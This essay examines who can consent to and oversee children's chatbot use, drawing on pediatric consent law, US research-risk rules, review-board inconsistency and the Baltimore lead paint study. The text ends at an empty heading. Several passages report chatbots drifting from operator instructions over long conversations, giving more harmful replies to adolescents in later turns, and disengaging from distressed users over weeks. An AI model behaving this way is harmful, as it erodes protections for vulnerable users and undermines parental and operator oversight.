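# Who can consent to and oversee AI interactions for users who cannot evaluate them

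## Consent, permission and assent when neither child nor parent can judge an AI system

A ten-year-old wants to use a chatbot, and the company that runs it asks a parent to approve the account. The parent can read the terms, type in a few questions and look through the settings. Even then, neither the parent nor the child can judge how the chatbot will behave in the third month of use, after dozens of conversations in which the child has perhaps told it things that nobody in the family has heard.

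Medicine has dealt for decades with decisions that one person makes for another who cannot decide alone. Bioethicists call the decision-maker a proxy, and a child's proxy is nearly always a parent. The pediatric rules for proxies are the natural starting point for AI products, but they developed around treatments that a doctor could explain, and a chatbot differs from those treatments in several ways.

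### What the parent gives and what the child gives

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary and informed agreement to what others will do to them. *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics, lists its parts. The doctor explains, in language the patient can understand, the condition, the proposed treatment and its chances of success, the risks, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The doctor then checks that the patient has understood and assesses, if only tacitly, the patient's capacity to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision. Finally, the patient must be free to choose without coercion or manipulation.

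A ten-year-old usually lacks the capacity to make a serious medical decision, so a parent decides. Many people call this consent by proxy, but the Academy found serious problems with that phrase. Consent expresses a person's own beliefs, values and goals, so nobody can give it for somebody else. Treating a parent's word as the child's consent would also, in practice, leave a doctor who followed it with little responsibility. The Academy held that pediatricians owe duties to the child whatever the parents wish. It therefore speaks of parental permission, which requires everything that informed consent requires but leaves the doctor responsible for the child.

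Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, describe the same limit in terms of knowledge. Parents can observe and interpret a child's needs, but only from outside, and they lack the first-person knowledge that gives adult patients authority over their own treatment. (Relatives who decide for an adult can at least ask what that person used to want.)

Assent is the child's own part in the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983), which governs US research on children, defines it as the child's affirmative agreement and does not count a mere failure to object. For ordinary care, the Academy asks doctors to help the child understand the condition, explain what to expect, watch for pressure from others, and then ask whether the child is willing. Doctors should ask only if they intend to weigh the answer, and if the child will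 be treated regardless, they should say so beforehand. A child's dissent, meaning refusal in words or behavior, can bind the adults, most obviously in research that offers the child no benefit.

Researchers do not always involve children in the way assent requires. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues, 2026) cites parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomised trial. Some children in cancer research did not know they were taking part.

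Specialists also disagree about what assent is for. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a scoping review that searched 11 databases and included 29 articles on clinical care, found wide agreement that assent has moral value but little agreement beyond that. Assent referred both to learning what a child prefers over the course of an illness and to the separate process of helping the child mature. Some justifications rested on assent's good effects and others on its worth in itself, but it was often unclear which.

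Defining assent has proved just as hard. *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research* describes an expert panel that revised its definition several times, dropped the expectation that a child's decision be "reasonable" and "rational", and ended with 14 of 18 members in agreement. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* raises the more basic problem of how a child who is not competent to consent can give "affirmative agreement". According to *Developing a new justification for assent*, some scholars have come to doubt that assent is useful at all.

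This dispute affects how a chatbot should seek a child's assent. If assent records a preference, tapping "I agree" is almost enough, but if it is part of how a child learns to make decisions, it requires repeated conversation with an adult for as long as the child uses the product. The second view suits a product that a child will use for months, and the Academy leaned toward it when it warned that "assent forms" could never replace the relationship between doctor and patient.

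### Standards that guide and limit a proxy

A child's proxy is usually expected to follow the best interests standard, which means choosing what best serves that child. The Academy concedes that families differ widely about what is best, for religious and cultural reasons among others, and that the law leaves parents broad discretion. A separate standard, the harm principle, allows the state to override a parent only to prevent serious harm. In pediatrics, it goes back to the physician and ethicist Douglas Diekema. Parents can therefore choose something less than the best for their child and still keep the right to decide.

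Rotermund reports in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions* that 17 scholars who had defended different standards agreed on six recommendations. They say parents should have wide but limited discretion. Clinicians should turn to the state when every less restrictive option has failed and the parent's decision either leaves the child's basic interests unmet or creates a significant risk of serious, imminent harm. Approving a mediocre chatbot is well within that discretion. Harm that builds up over months of conversation is hard to call imminent, so it may not meet the test until it affects the child's basic interests.

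Parental power shrinks as children grow. The leading English case is *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), decided by the House of Lords. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls under 16, unsuccessfully challenged government guidance that allowed doctors, in unusual cases, to give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Lord Fraser held that parental rights exist for the child's benefit, and he endorsed an earlier judge's description of custody as "a dwindling right". Lord Scarman held that the parent's right yields when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to decide the matter in question, and this became the test.

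Doctors now call this Gillick competence. The MDU, a British medical defence organisation, explains in its guide *Gillick competence* that doctors judge it separately for each decision. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (Chng, Tern and colleagues, 2025) adds that more complicated decisions require greater competence. Gillick competence mainly gives minors a right to consent to treatment, because parents or a court may still override a competent minor's refusal when treatment is in the child's best interests, as Allen and colleagues point out.

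*Gillick* concerned medical treatment. If a court applied its test to chatbots, it would have to ask whether the child understands how the product may behave and affect its user over months, which most adults would not understand either.

### What the standard model assumes about parents

All of this assumes that the proxy cares about the child, can understand the choice, and can monitor what happens afterward. The first assumption holds for most parents, and child protection law exists for cases where it does not.

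The other two hold well enough in medicine. One of the Academy's examples is an orthopedic device for an 11-year-old with a curved spine. The parent does not need to know orthopedics, because a doctor explains what the device does and what the alternatives are. Afterwards the parent can see whether the child wears it and whether it hurts, and can call the clinic. Parents also know things the doctor does not. *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment* lists, as one benefit of permission, that it may reveal facts and values relevant to the child's treatment.

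A parent considering a chatbot still has that last kind of knowledge. The parent may know that the child is lonely, or believes anything said with confidence, but lacks knowledge of the product.

### Why a chatbot is hard for a parent to judge

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes replies word by word by predicting what is likely to come next. In most products the choice of words is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. The answers also depend on who appears to be asking. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) gave 13 models 500 questions of the kind that children aged 7 to 11 ask, and had another AI model grade the replies from 1 to 5. With no sign that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When an instruction gave the child's age, every model scored above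 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. The researchers did not calibrate the grader against expert scores, so the large gap is more informative than the exact figures. It makes a parent's own test of a chatbot less reliable, because a parent who types "I am ten" may get better answers than a ten-year-old who doesn't mention their age.

A second difficulty is that a chatbot can follow its instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, typically steers it with written instructions placed before the conversation. As the conversation grows, those instructions become a smaller part of the text the model works from. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift from instructions within as few as eight rounds, with this dilution as a suspected cause. The topic matters too. In *The Assistant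 Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing coding and writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, even though nobody was trying to make them. A parent who tries a few homework questions is probably testing the chatbot on topics where its behavior is most stable.

The evidence on young users comes largely from simulation. Arif and colleagues had a model play the child for five turns and found that the quality of replies often fell, on some measures by almost a full point. The weaker models declined most, mainly because they fell back on stock refusals and lost warmth. Harmful content did not generally increase. Telling the tested models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline. *SaplingGuard* (2026), a study of conversations with adolescents, found that the share of harmful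 replies, averaged over nine models, rose from 9.65% on the first turn to 23.23% on the third. Adding a guardrail system held the third-turn figure to 5.17%. The two studies differ in ages and scoring and disagree about what goes wrong, so the safest conclusion is that first replies overstate how well a system performs over a longer conversation.

Sessions with older adults support the same conclusion. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) recorded drift in 160 of 449 sessions with a voice assistant. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle of the session, after a relative who watched only the first few minutes would have left.

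A chatbot's behavior can also change over weeks. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the conversations of 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, set up to remember earlier sessions. When users were distressed, the chatbot asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. When the distress was internal, it increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere. The mix of distress and other topics that users brought did not detectably change. The researchers warn that averages from week one can mask disengagement in week four. The study was not of children, and it did not track changes beyond four weeks.

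A company can also change the product after a parent has agreed to it. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes linked parent and teenager accounts, with extra content protections that the parent, but not the teenager, can switch off. OpenAI launched these controls in September 2025 and expanded its alerts to parents in July 2026 to include bans of linked teenagers' accounts for violent activity. That change probably helps, but parents who linked accounts at launch had agreed to a different arrangement. A company can likewise replace the underlying model after parents have agreed.

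Finally, the conversation is private. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, linking accounts lets parents control some settings and receive safety notifications in limited situations, but not read what the teenager and the chatbot write. *What Parents Can See* (2026) notes that most parents do not know how their children use generative AI. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) adds that this keeps them from picturing realistic uses.

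Giving parents full access could deter some children from seeking help. Lord Fraser worried that without confidentiality some girls would not seek a doctor's advice, and a child whose trouble lies at home has the same reason to keep quiet. Chatbots do not reliably direct such children to other help. Arif and colleagues examined 65 chatbot replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming, and only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult outside the situation.

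### Authority to decide and competence to decide

Authority is the recognised standing to say yes or no for the child, and it comes with being a parent or guardian. In the US research rules, a parent is a biological or adoptive parent, and a guardian is someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. Neither definition mentions what the person knows. Competence to decide here means being in a position to decide well, which requires both capacity and the relevant facts. The parent at the sign-up screen has full authority and, very likely, full capacity, but lacks the facts about month three and cannot get them by reading the terms more carefully.

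Under English law, a child under 16 must show competence to gain the authority to consent, but a parent has that authority without showing competence. Lord Fraser thought this sound for most purposes because parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases. He also thought a doctor might sometimes be a better judge of what medical advice would serve a girl's welfare. A parent's ignorance is tolerable in medicine because the doctor explains the choice, checks that the parent has understood, and is separately responsible for the child. A parent who approves a chatbot has only the company that supplies it to do these things.

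A parent can reasonably permit something they cannot evaluate when someone competent has examined it and had the power to refuse it. Parents put children in cars without understanding brakes, but someone who does understand brakes has tested them. Brakes also work the same way whoever is in the car, whereas an AI system may behave differently after three months of conversation with a child. US research rules require a review committee that can examine a study and refuse it, and they also cap the risks that a parent may accept on a child's behalf.

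## The US rules for research on children: risks that parents may not accept for them

The limit on the risks parents may accept for a child came out of a dispute in the 1970s over whether anyone may enroll a child in research that will not help that child. Medicine depends on such research. For example, a new drug often needs a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how the body absorbs and clears the drug so that doctors can set a dose. Children in these studies typically get no medical benefit that makes up for the risk (Wendler 2006, *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*), but without the studies doctors have to guess at doses. In 2004, Shah, Whittle and colleagues reported in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* that about 70% of medications lacked enough data for use in children.

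### Ramsey and McCormick

Paul Ramsey, a theologian, argued in *The Patient as Person* (1970) that nobody may volunteer a child for research of this kind. Reports from Willowbrook State School in New York had helped convince him. A researcher there had fed hepatitis virus to children with intellectual disabilities, and parents who agreed to the study could skip the school's long waiting list.

Ramsey argued that research that does not treat its subject requires that subject's own informed consent. A young child cannot give it, and a parent cannot give it for the child, because parents hold their authority in order to care for and protect the child. Parents may volunteer themselves for research, but not their child. Ramsey objected even to harmless procedures, because he thought they take away a person's right to decide how far, when and in what way to give something of themselves to others.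 He knew that children as a group would lose out if researchers followed his rule. He considered it immoral either to do the research or to abandon it, and advised researchers to "sin bravely" by avoiding harm to the child in front of them.

Richard McCormick, another theologian, replied in 1974, and he and Ramsey were still arguing in print in 1977, according to DRZE's German bibliography *The Ramsey-McCormick Debate*. McCormick held that everyone, including children, has a duty to help others when doing so is only a small burden. An infant cannot agree to a blood test that will help other infants, but in his view the infant ought to agree, so a parent may presume that agreement. He limited the argument to research with no more than minimal risk.

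Ramsey answered that if "ought to agree" counts as agreement, researchers could conscript any adult who ought to volunteer. This did not trouble McCormick, who favored conscripting adults, but it did trouble the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress had set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on people. The Commission considered both positions in *Research Involving Children* (1977). It argued that consent protects a person's freedom to refuse even things they ought to do, so nobody can infer consent from a duty. The Commission also noticed that McCormick's argument left parents with nothing to decide, because if the child's duty justifies the blood test, it does so whether or not a parent agrees.

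The Commission also criticized Ramsey's rule. It objected that the rule would forbid researchers to observe children or give them a pencil-and-paper test, and would treat a child who cannot consent in the same way as one who refuses. The rule also relied on a clear line between research that helps its subjects and research that does not, but a study of a chronic disease may or may not end up helping the children in it. Ramsey charged that research that does not help children uses them merely as a means. The Commission replied that an army also uses conscripts as a means, but may not do whatever it likes with them. These are good reasons to doubt a total ban. The weakest of them as an answer to Ramsey is that observation and pencil-and-paper tests carry little risk, since he objected to harmless research as well, and the Commission granted that his position was consistent.

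Others took positions between the two. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed asking whether a child could reasonably object to the research. In a paper for the Commission, William Bartholome defended research on willing children as moral education, since a child of six or seven can learn from helping others. The Commission saw some merit in this argument but thought it was incomplete, because infants do not learn in this way and Bartholome had not explained why involving them would be wrong.

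### From the Commission to the federal rules

The Commission recommended that research on children go ahead if a review board finds that the study is scientifically sound, that the researchers have worked first on animals, adults and older children where that makes sense, and that the risk stays under a limit that depends on what the child stands to gain. It agreed with McCormick that healthy children may bear some risk for the sake of others, but it addressed Ramsey's worry by requiring that risk to be small.

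Two of the eleven commissioners, Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle, dissented from the recommendation to let children with a disorder bear slightly more than minimal risk in research that will not benefit them. The Commission also admitted in its chapter on ethics that when other people stand to gain a great deal, minimal risk looks like "a purely arbitrary cut-off point" unless there is a further argument for it.

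The government adopted most of this scheme in March 1983, and the text is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017). The rules apply to research that the department conducts or supports, and the Food and Drug Administration has parallel rules for the products it regulates. According to *Clearing Muddy Waters*, an article on research into rare diseases, the rules then went more than 35 years without a substantive revision.

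### The four categories

An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on people before it begins, has to place each study of children in one of four categories. It can approve studies in three of them itself. All four call for parental permission and, where the children are capable of giving it, their own assent.

Section 46.404 covers research with no more than minimal risk, which the general research rules define as harm or discomfort no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. The research need not offer the child any benefit, and the board may accept one parent's permission. The Commission gave blood samples, routine immunizations and most questionnaires as examples of minimal risk. It considered the risk of a questionnaire more than minimal if the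 questions cause enough anxiety, or if the answers go to people or institutions that may use them against the child.

Section 46.405 allows more than minimal risk if the study offers the prospect of direct benefit, meaning a reasonable chance of helping the child who bears the risk. There is no fixed upper limit on the risk, but the expected benefit must justify it, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives. One parent's permission is again enough. A trial of a dangerous new cancer drug would fall into this category when the standard treatments have failed.

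The benefit has to come from the procedure that carries the risk, so boards assess each procedure in a study separately. Wendler gives the example of a trial in which every child receives the standard treatment for malaria and half also receive an experimental drug. The board sets aside the standard treatment, which the children would get anyway. It then asks whether the experimental drug offers each group of eligible children at least as good a balance of risk and benefit as the alternatives, including no extra drug. Finally, it considers the extra blood draws that the researchers want. These help nobody in the trial, and the drug's possible benefit cannot justify them, so the board must hold their whole risk, which Wendler calls a net risk, to the limit for research without benefit.

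Section 46.406 covers research that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. The risk can be no more than "a minor increase over minimal risk". The study must be likely to yield knowledge of vital importance about the subjects' own disorder or condition, and it must involve experiences reasonably similar to those already part of their medical, social or educational situation. The Commission wanted this similarity partly because a child who has had a procedure before knows what agreeing to it means. Both parents must give permission, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child. A child in state care also needs an independent advocate. For this category, the Commission had gone further and asked boards to confirm that the children had good relationships with their parents, if necessary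 by sending a psychologist or nurse to watch them together.

A board cannot approve a study that exceeds these limits. It can refer the study under section 46.407 to the Secretary of Health and Human Services if it believes the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The Secretary consults a panel of experts and invites public comment before deciding. The section sets no maximum risk and requires no benefit to the child, but the study must follow sound ethical principles and both parents must give permission.

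### When a child's assent counts, and when a parent's permission does not

The Commission wanted researchers to obtain assent from every child aged seven or older who could reasonably be consulted. It also wanted a child's objection to be binding at any age, unless the study offered the child an important benefit available only through research.

The Department of Health and Human Services left the age out of its rules. Boards decide whether children are capable of assent by considering their ages, maturity and psychological state, either for each child or for everyone in a study at once. A board can waive assent if the children's capability is too limited for anyone to consult them reasonably, if the research offers the kind of benefit that the Commission had in mind, or in circumstances where it could waive an adult's consent. The rules have no separate clause about objections. A ten-year-old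 who refuses has not assented, which is usually enough to keep the child out of the study, but the rules don't give the same protection to a three-year-old who screams and pulls away, because the board will probably have found three-year-olds incapable of assent. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011), a report from a conference of researchers, officials and ethicists, argues that practice should go beyond the rules here. It says that even a four-year-old can choose not to take part, and that researchers must honor a deliberate objection.

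Section 46.408(c) also lets a board waive parental permission when a study concerns a condition or a group of children for which permission "is not a reasonable requirement to protect the subjects". The only example in the rule is neglected or abused children. The board must substitute another suitable protection, and the waiver must not conflict with other laws. The clause treats permission as a safeguard for the child, and permission does not serve that purpose when the parents are the danger.

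The Commission had listed more situations than the rule names. One was research on conditions such as pregnancy or drug addiction, for which some states let adolescents get treatment without telling their parents. Like Lord Fraser in *Gillick*, the Commission saw that requiring parents' involvement could keep teenagers from getting help, here by preventing research that would improve their care. Another was research on mature minors that posed essentially no more than minimal risk. A third was research on children whose parents are "legally or functionally incompetent", which presumably means parents who cannot make decisions in general, not capable parents who lack the facts about one product.

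The Commission also described who could stand in for a parent. A nurse or doctor not involved in the research could explain it to a teenager and make clear that refusing would not affect the teenager's care. For battered children, a social worker or pediatric nurse could act as a surrogate parent, stay with the child during the study and support the child's wish to stop. Levine and colleagues point out that the federal rule requires a substitute but gives no examples.

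### A ceiling first, a choice beneath it

Parents cannot overrule a board's rejection of a study, however well informed or willing they are. They can still refuse a study that the board has approved, and usually the child can too. A board may waive the child's assent or the parents' permission, but nobody can waive the board's review of research that these rules cover.

Ramsey and McCormick argued about whether a parent's permission could ever justify using a child for the benefit of others. The federal rules rely less on that permission, because experts first exclude the studies that no child should be in, and parents then decide whether any of the remaining studies suits their child. The Commission had suggested a similar role for permission in a more charitable reading of McCormick, in which a parent's agreement protects the child but does not help justify the research. If the board has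 done its job, a parent who completely misunderstands a study under section 46.404 has exposed the child to no more risk than everyday life does.

Section 46.405 protects children less, because its limit on risk depends on how much benefit the board expects. A Maryland court later set its own limit on what parents may permit, so boards do not always make the final decision. But in research without benefit to the child, the child's protection depends almost entirely on how a board interprets "minimal risk".

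### Rival readings of minimal risk

The Commission had defined minimal risk by the daily lives and routine examinations of *healthy children*. The government left out the words "healthy children" when it adopted its definition in 1981, and the preamble referred instead to the daily life "of the subjects of the research", according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004). The report explains that if the standard depends on the subjects, a study can expose children who live with violence or painful treatment to equally high risks and still count as minimal risk, although the same risks would be more than minimal for more fortunate children. The Institute and several advisory bodies have therefore urged boards to use healthy children as the standard again, and in 2005 a federal advisory committee recommended comparing research with the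 lives of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments".

That specifies whose risks to use for the comparison, but not why those risks should set the limit. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) sets three requirements for an answer. It must apply to children of every age, from infants to teenagers who cannot yet decide for themselves (generality). It must fit widely shared beliefs about how adults may treat children (fidelity). And it must give persuasive reasons for setting the limit at one level rather than another, without sacrificing any child unduly or blocking valuable research (defensibility). Binik tests four readings against these requirements.

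On the narrowest reading, minimal risk means the risk of a healthy child's routine medical examination. This gives boards a fairly definite list of procedures and applies generally, at least in countries where children of all ages have check-ups. Few parents would find it shocking. Binik rejects this reading as hard to defend, because doctors perform check-ups to benefit the child, so the risks parents accept there are a poor guide to which risks are acceptable when the child gains nothing. Wendler's objection is practical. The check-up guidelines that the American Academy of Pediatrics endorses recommend measuring height, weight, head circumference, vision and hearing, and the only invasive test for healthy children is a heel prick at birth. A board that kept strictly to that list would have to reject almost all research that offers the child no benefit.

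Wendler's own proposal, published in 2005, compares research with charity. Children plant crops, dig wells and visit the sick to help strangers, and society encourages this even though the help may not work. The comparison fits common beliefs about raising children, so it meets the test of fidelity. Binik thinks it is too narrow, because children also take small risks for public goods that are not charity, such as religious harmony or cleaner air. That objection could probably be answered by widening the category. The proposal has more trouble with generality. Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for people in need, allows nobody under 16 on its construction sites and has no activities for children under five. A standard based on charity gives no reason to include infants in research, although infants need research of their own.

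In 1980, Terrence Ackerman proposed allowing research risks up to the level that parents may properly impose for a child's moral education. Parents make children wash dishes, which risks a cut, and take them on boring errands, partly to teach them to consider other people. The comparison is natural, so the proposal again meets the test of fidelity, but it fails on defensibility on either reading of the limit. If the limit is whatever the law tolerates, researchers could do anything short of neglect. If it is what parents *should* do, good parents disagree. Binik's example is James Mill, who had his son John Stuart learning Greek at three and Latin at eight. John Stuart became one of the most influential philosophers in English, but he blamed this training for the depression he suffered by the age of twenty. The proposal also fails on generality, because parents do not give infants a moral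 education. The Commission had made much the same complaint about Bartholome forty years before Binik.

Binik defends the reading based on daily life. It applies to children generally, since a baby in a stroller and a teenager on a bicycle both run everyday risks suited to their age. It also fits the common belief that the ordinary activities of children who are doing well are permissible. To keep war zones and abusive homes from raising the limit on risk, Binik counts only the daily lives of children who are doing well, which includes having good health, close relationships and time to play.

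An older defense of allowing research with an everyday level of risk is that it adds no risk, because a child who is having blood drawn is not at that moment falling off a swing. Binik accepts this for some procedures but points out that a child may leave the clinic with an experimental drug still in the body and then go cycling, and so face both risks together. Binik therefore offers another defense, that everyday risks are reasonable to accept for the sake of the kind of life a community values.

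Wendler objects that people ignore everyday risks out of psychological habit, and that habit is not a justification. Psychologists have found that people judge probabilities badly. Binik replies that people mostly ask whether an activity is worthwhile, and only secondarily how dangerous it is. Parents driving to the grocery store do not look up accident statistics, and most would still go if shown them. Another objection is that daily activities benefit the child while research may not. Binik answers that many daily activities do not benefit the child, such as riding along on a parent's work errand or taking out the recycling.

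This is the best of the four readings, mainly because it is the only one that covers infants and still leaves room for useful research. It explains why people accept ordinary risks, but is less useful for measuring them. Binik says that evidence about accident rates should inform the limit but not be the main guide to it. That gives little help to a board member deciding whether a skin test falls above or below the limit. The benchmark can also change, because what counts as an ordinary childhood changes, and talking to a chatbot may now be part of one.

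### How boards apply the standard

Researchers disagreed about these categories before the rules took effect. In a 1981 survey that the Institute of Medicine describes, 14% of pediatric researchers and department heads rated puncturing a baby's eardrum as minimal risk or less, 46% as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 40% as more than a minor increase.

Two decades later, Shah and colleagues put similar questions to the people in charge of applying the rules. Between May and August 2002, they telephoned 188 chairs of IRBs that reviewed pediatric research (84% of those eligible) and asked them to rate procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Some of the answers appear below, in rows that do not add up to 100% because chairs could say they did not know.

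| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw (10 mL) | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs rated as minimal risk. The spread of answers on the skin test matters because each answer leads to a different rule. If the test offers the child no benefit, the 23% could approve it with one parent's permission. The 43% would need both parents' permission, and could approve it only for children with a relevant condition. The 27% could not approve it even with parental permission unless the Secretary intervened. Shah and colleagues add that allergy skin testing is a routine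 test, so by the wording of the definition most of the chairs had rated its risk too high.

The chairs also disagreed about what counts as a prospect of direct benefit. Sixty percent included psychological counseling that was not part of the research, and 10% included paying the children, although federal guidance excludes payment. These mistakes may be more dangerous than overrating a risk, which blocks a useful study, because a board that sees a direct benefit where there is none moves the study into section 46.405, where the fixed limit on risk no longer applies.

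The chairs in the telephone survey answered questions about hypothetical studies without the colleagues they would normally consult, and the Institute of Medicine thought they might have agreed more with one another about real ones. But the Institute also cites analyses of actual decisions, mostly cases in which several boards reviewed the same study, and these show similar variation.

Shah and colleagues also argued that many chairs were too cautious. By their estimate, a single rush-hour car trip across town carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child, the same as the drug study that 59% of the chairs rated as more than a minor increase. In 2005 David Wendler, a co-author of the survey, worked with Ezekiel Emanuel and others to estimate the risks of daily life. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* reports two of their results.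 Children face a risk as high as 1 in 250 of going to hospital with an injury, and people aged 15 to 19 face a daily risk of accidental death of 1 in 100,000, which equals the estimated risk of death in the drug study.

The daily risk used in that comparison is too high to describe an average day. A risk of 1 in 100,000 every day comes to about 1 in 274 over a year, so a high school with 1,000 students would lose three or four of them to accidents every year, which ordinary schools do not. The estimate for car trips has the same problem, since two such trips on each of 180 school days would add up to nearly the same yearly risk. If the true daily figure is a tenth as large, the drug study would carry as much risk of death as ten ordinary days, and probably more than ten for an 11-year-old, who does not yet drive. Whether that exceeds the risks of daily life depends on whether a board compares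 it with a day, a month or a year, and the definition does not include a period. Some of the chairs who rejected the study may have understood the risk correctly but used a shorter period.

The evidence that boards are inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that they are too cautious. Wendler himself says only that he suspects they are too cautious, in Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies*, where he advises researchers to bring boards data on risk. John Lantos, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Chicago, has called boards' decisions on minimal risk "amateurish" and "idiosyncratic". MDedge reports that he proposed replacing the boards with regional or national courts that would publish their rulings and build up precedents.

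Levine and colleagues describe a diabetes trial that was delayed at one site by inconsistency among review boards. Researchers wanted to test whether oral insulin could prevent type 1 diabetes in children who had relatives with the disease and warning signs in their blood. Fourteen boards approved the trial, but another refused because it thought that the children, who were not ill, had no "condition" in the sense of section 46.406. It added that if they did have one, the sugar in the screening test would be dangerous. The local investigator pointed out that a child weighing 35 kilograms would drink 61 grams of glucose, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board gave way six months after the first application, and until then parents at that site could not enroll their children in a trial that was open to parents elsewhere.

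## The Baltimore lead paint study: permission from parents who lacked the facts

Outsiders rarely see how a review board reached a decision, but two lawsuits brought a letter from Johns Hopkins University's board before Maryland's highest court. The board had approved a study in which the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a respected center for treating lead poisoning, measured lead in the blood of young children in Baltimore. Two mothers sued the institute. *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001), the court's opinion, describes the events in detail, though the record was thin because neither case had gone to trial.

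### Five groups of houses

Lead harms young children's thinking, growth and behavior, and very high levels can cause seizures, coma and death. US regulators banned it from house paint in 1978, but the old paint stayed on the walls, and children swallow its dust when they put their hands in their mouths. Removing all of it often cost more than a low-priced Baltimore house was worth, and some landlords abandoned their properties. The institute wanted to know how well cheaper repairs kept the dust down, and for how long. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid it $200,000 and sponsored the study jointly with a Maryland housing agency.

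| Group | Houses | Work done for the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old houses with lead paint | Up to $1,650: scraping and repainting loose paint, capping window wells, vacuuming and washing surfaces |
| 2 | Old houses with lead paint | Up to $3,500: the same, plus smoother floors and treatments to stop painted doors and windows rubbing |
| 3 | Old houses with lead paint | Up to $6,000–7,000: the same, plus new windows and coverings on some floors and stairs |
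| 4 | Old houses supposedly cleared of lead earlier | None |
| 5 | Houses built after 1980 | None |

The researchers planned for 25 houses in each group, and 108 houses took part in all. They looked for families who had a child between five months and four years old and no immediate plans to move. Over two years, they would repeatedly collect dust from the houses and blood from the children.

Some of these families already lived in the houses, and others moved in after the repairs. The institute helped landlords apply for public loans and grants to pay for the work. In return, it encouraged the landlords to rent to families with young children, and according to the court, it required this in at least one case.

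### What the mothers knew, and when

The institute told parents in its consent form that lead poisoning was a problem in Baltimore and that the repairs were "not intended, or expected, to completely remove exposure to lead". It offered small payments and free blood tests. It also promised to give parents their children's blood results and to discuss a summary of the house tests and ways to reduce exposure, but set no deadline.

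The institute did not clearly tell parents that it thought the children might absorb lead during the study, or that the children's blood would help show which repairs worked. It also did not explain that the study depended on a child staying in the house even if the readings rose. The court thought any reasonable parent would expect to be told these things.

Viola Hughes signed the form on March 10, 1993. Her daughter, Ericka Grimes, was nine months old and had lived in the house since birth. Dust that researchers had collected there the day before later showed "hot spots" with more lead than a fully renovated house might have. Ericka's blood lead was in the normal range in April. By September it was 32 micrograms per deciliter, which federal health officials then classed as highly elevated. The institute wrote to Hughes about the blood test two weeks later, but did not tell her about the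 hot spots until December 16, more than nine months after it had collected the dust. The court could not discover why dust results took months when blood results usually came back within days.

Both sides seemed to agree at the hearing that this house was in group 4, which received no repairs. Hughes's form described future repairs, so it was probably written for a different group in the study.

Catina Higgins rented her house in May 1994. A contractor had found lead paint and dust throughout it the previous December, and it had since received the middle level of repairs. The researchers sampled the dust in two ways that May. Wipe samples gave acceptable readings, and the institute said Maryland had written its safety limits for that kind of sample. An experimental vacuum collected 533 micrograms of lead per square foot from the first floor, above the limit of 200 for floors, and 2,274 from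 a windowsill, above the limit of 500. In June, the institute reported only the wipe results to Higgins and told her that no part of the house had more lead than a completely renovated one might.

The institute argued that the limits did not apply to its readings because its vacuum normally gave higher readings than wipes. That is a fair point about the limits, but in 1992 the institute had suggested that the vacuum gave higher readings because it was better at getting dust out of cracks and rough surfaces, which is a reason to mention the reading to someone with small children. Higgins's four-year-old son, Myron, had a blood lead level of 17.5 in June and 21 in late July. Higgins first heard in September that the dust levels were high. The institute pointed out that nobody knew Myron's level before the move. He gave the first sample less than four weeks after his mother signed the lease,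 so some of the lead may have come from an earlier home.

### What the court decided

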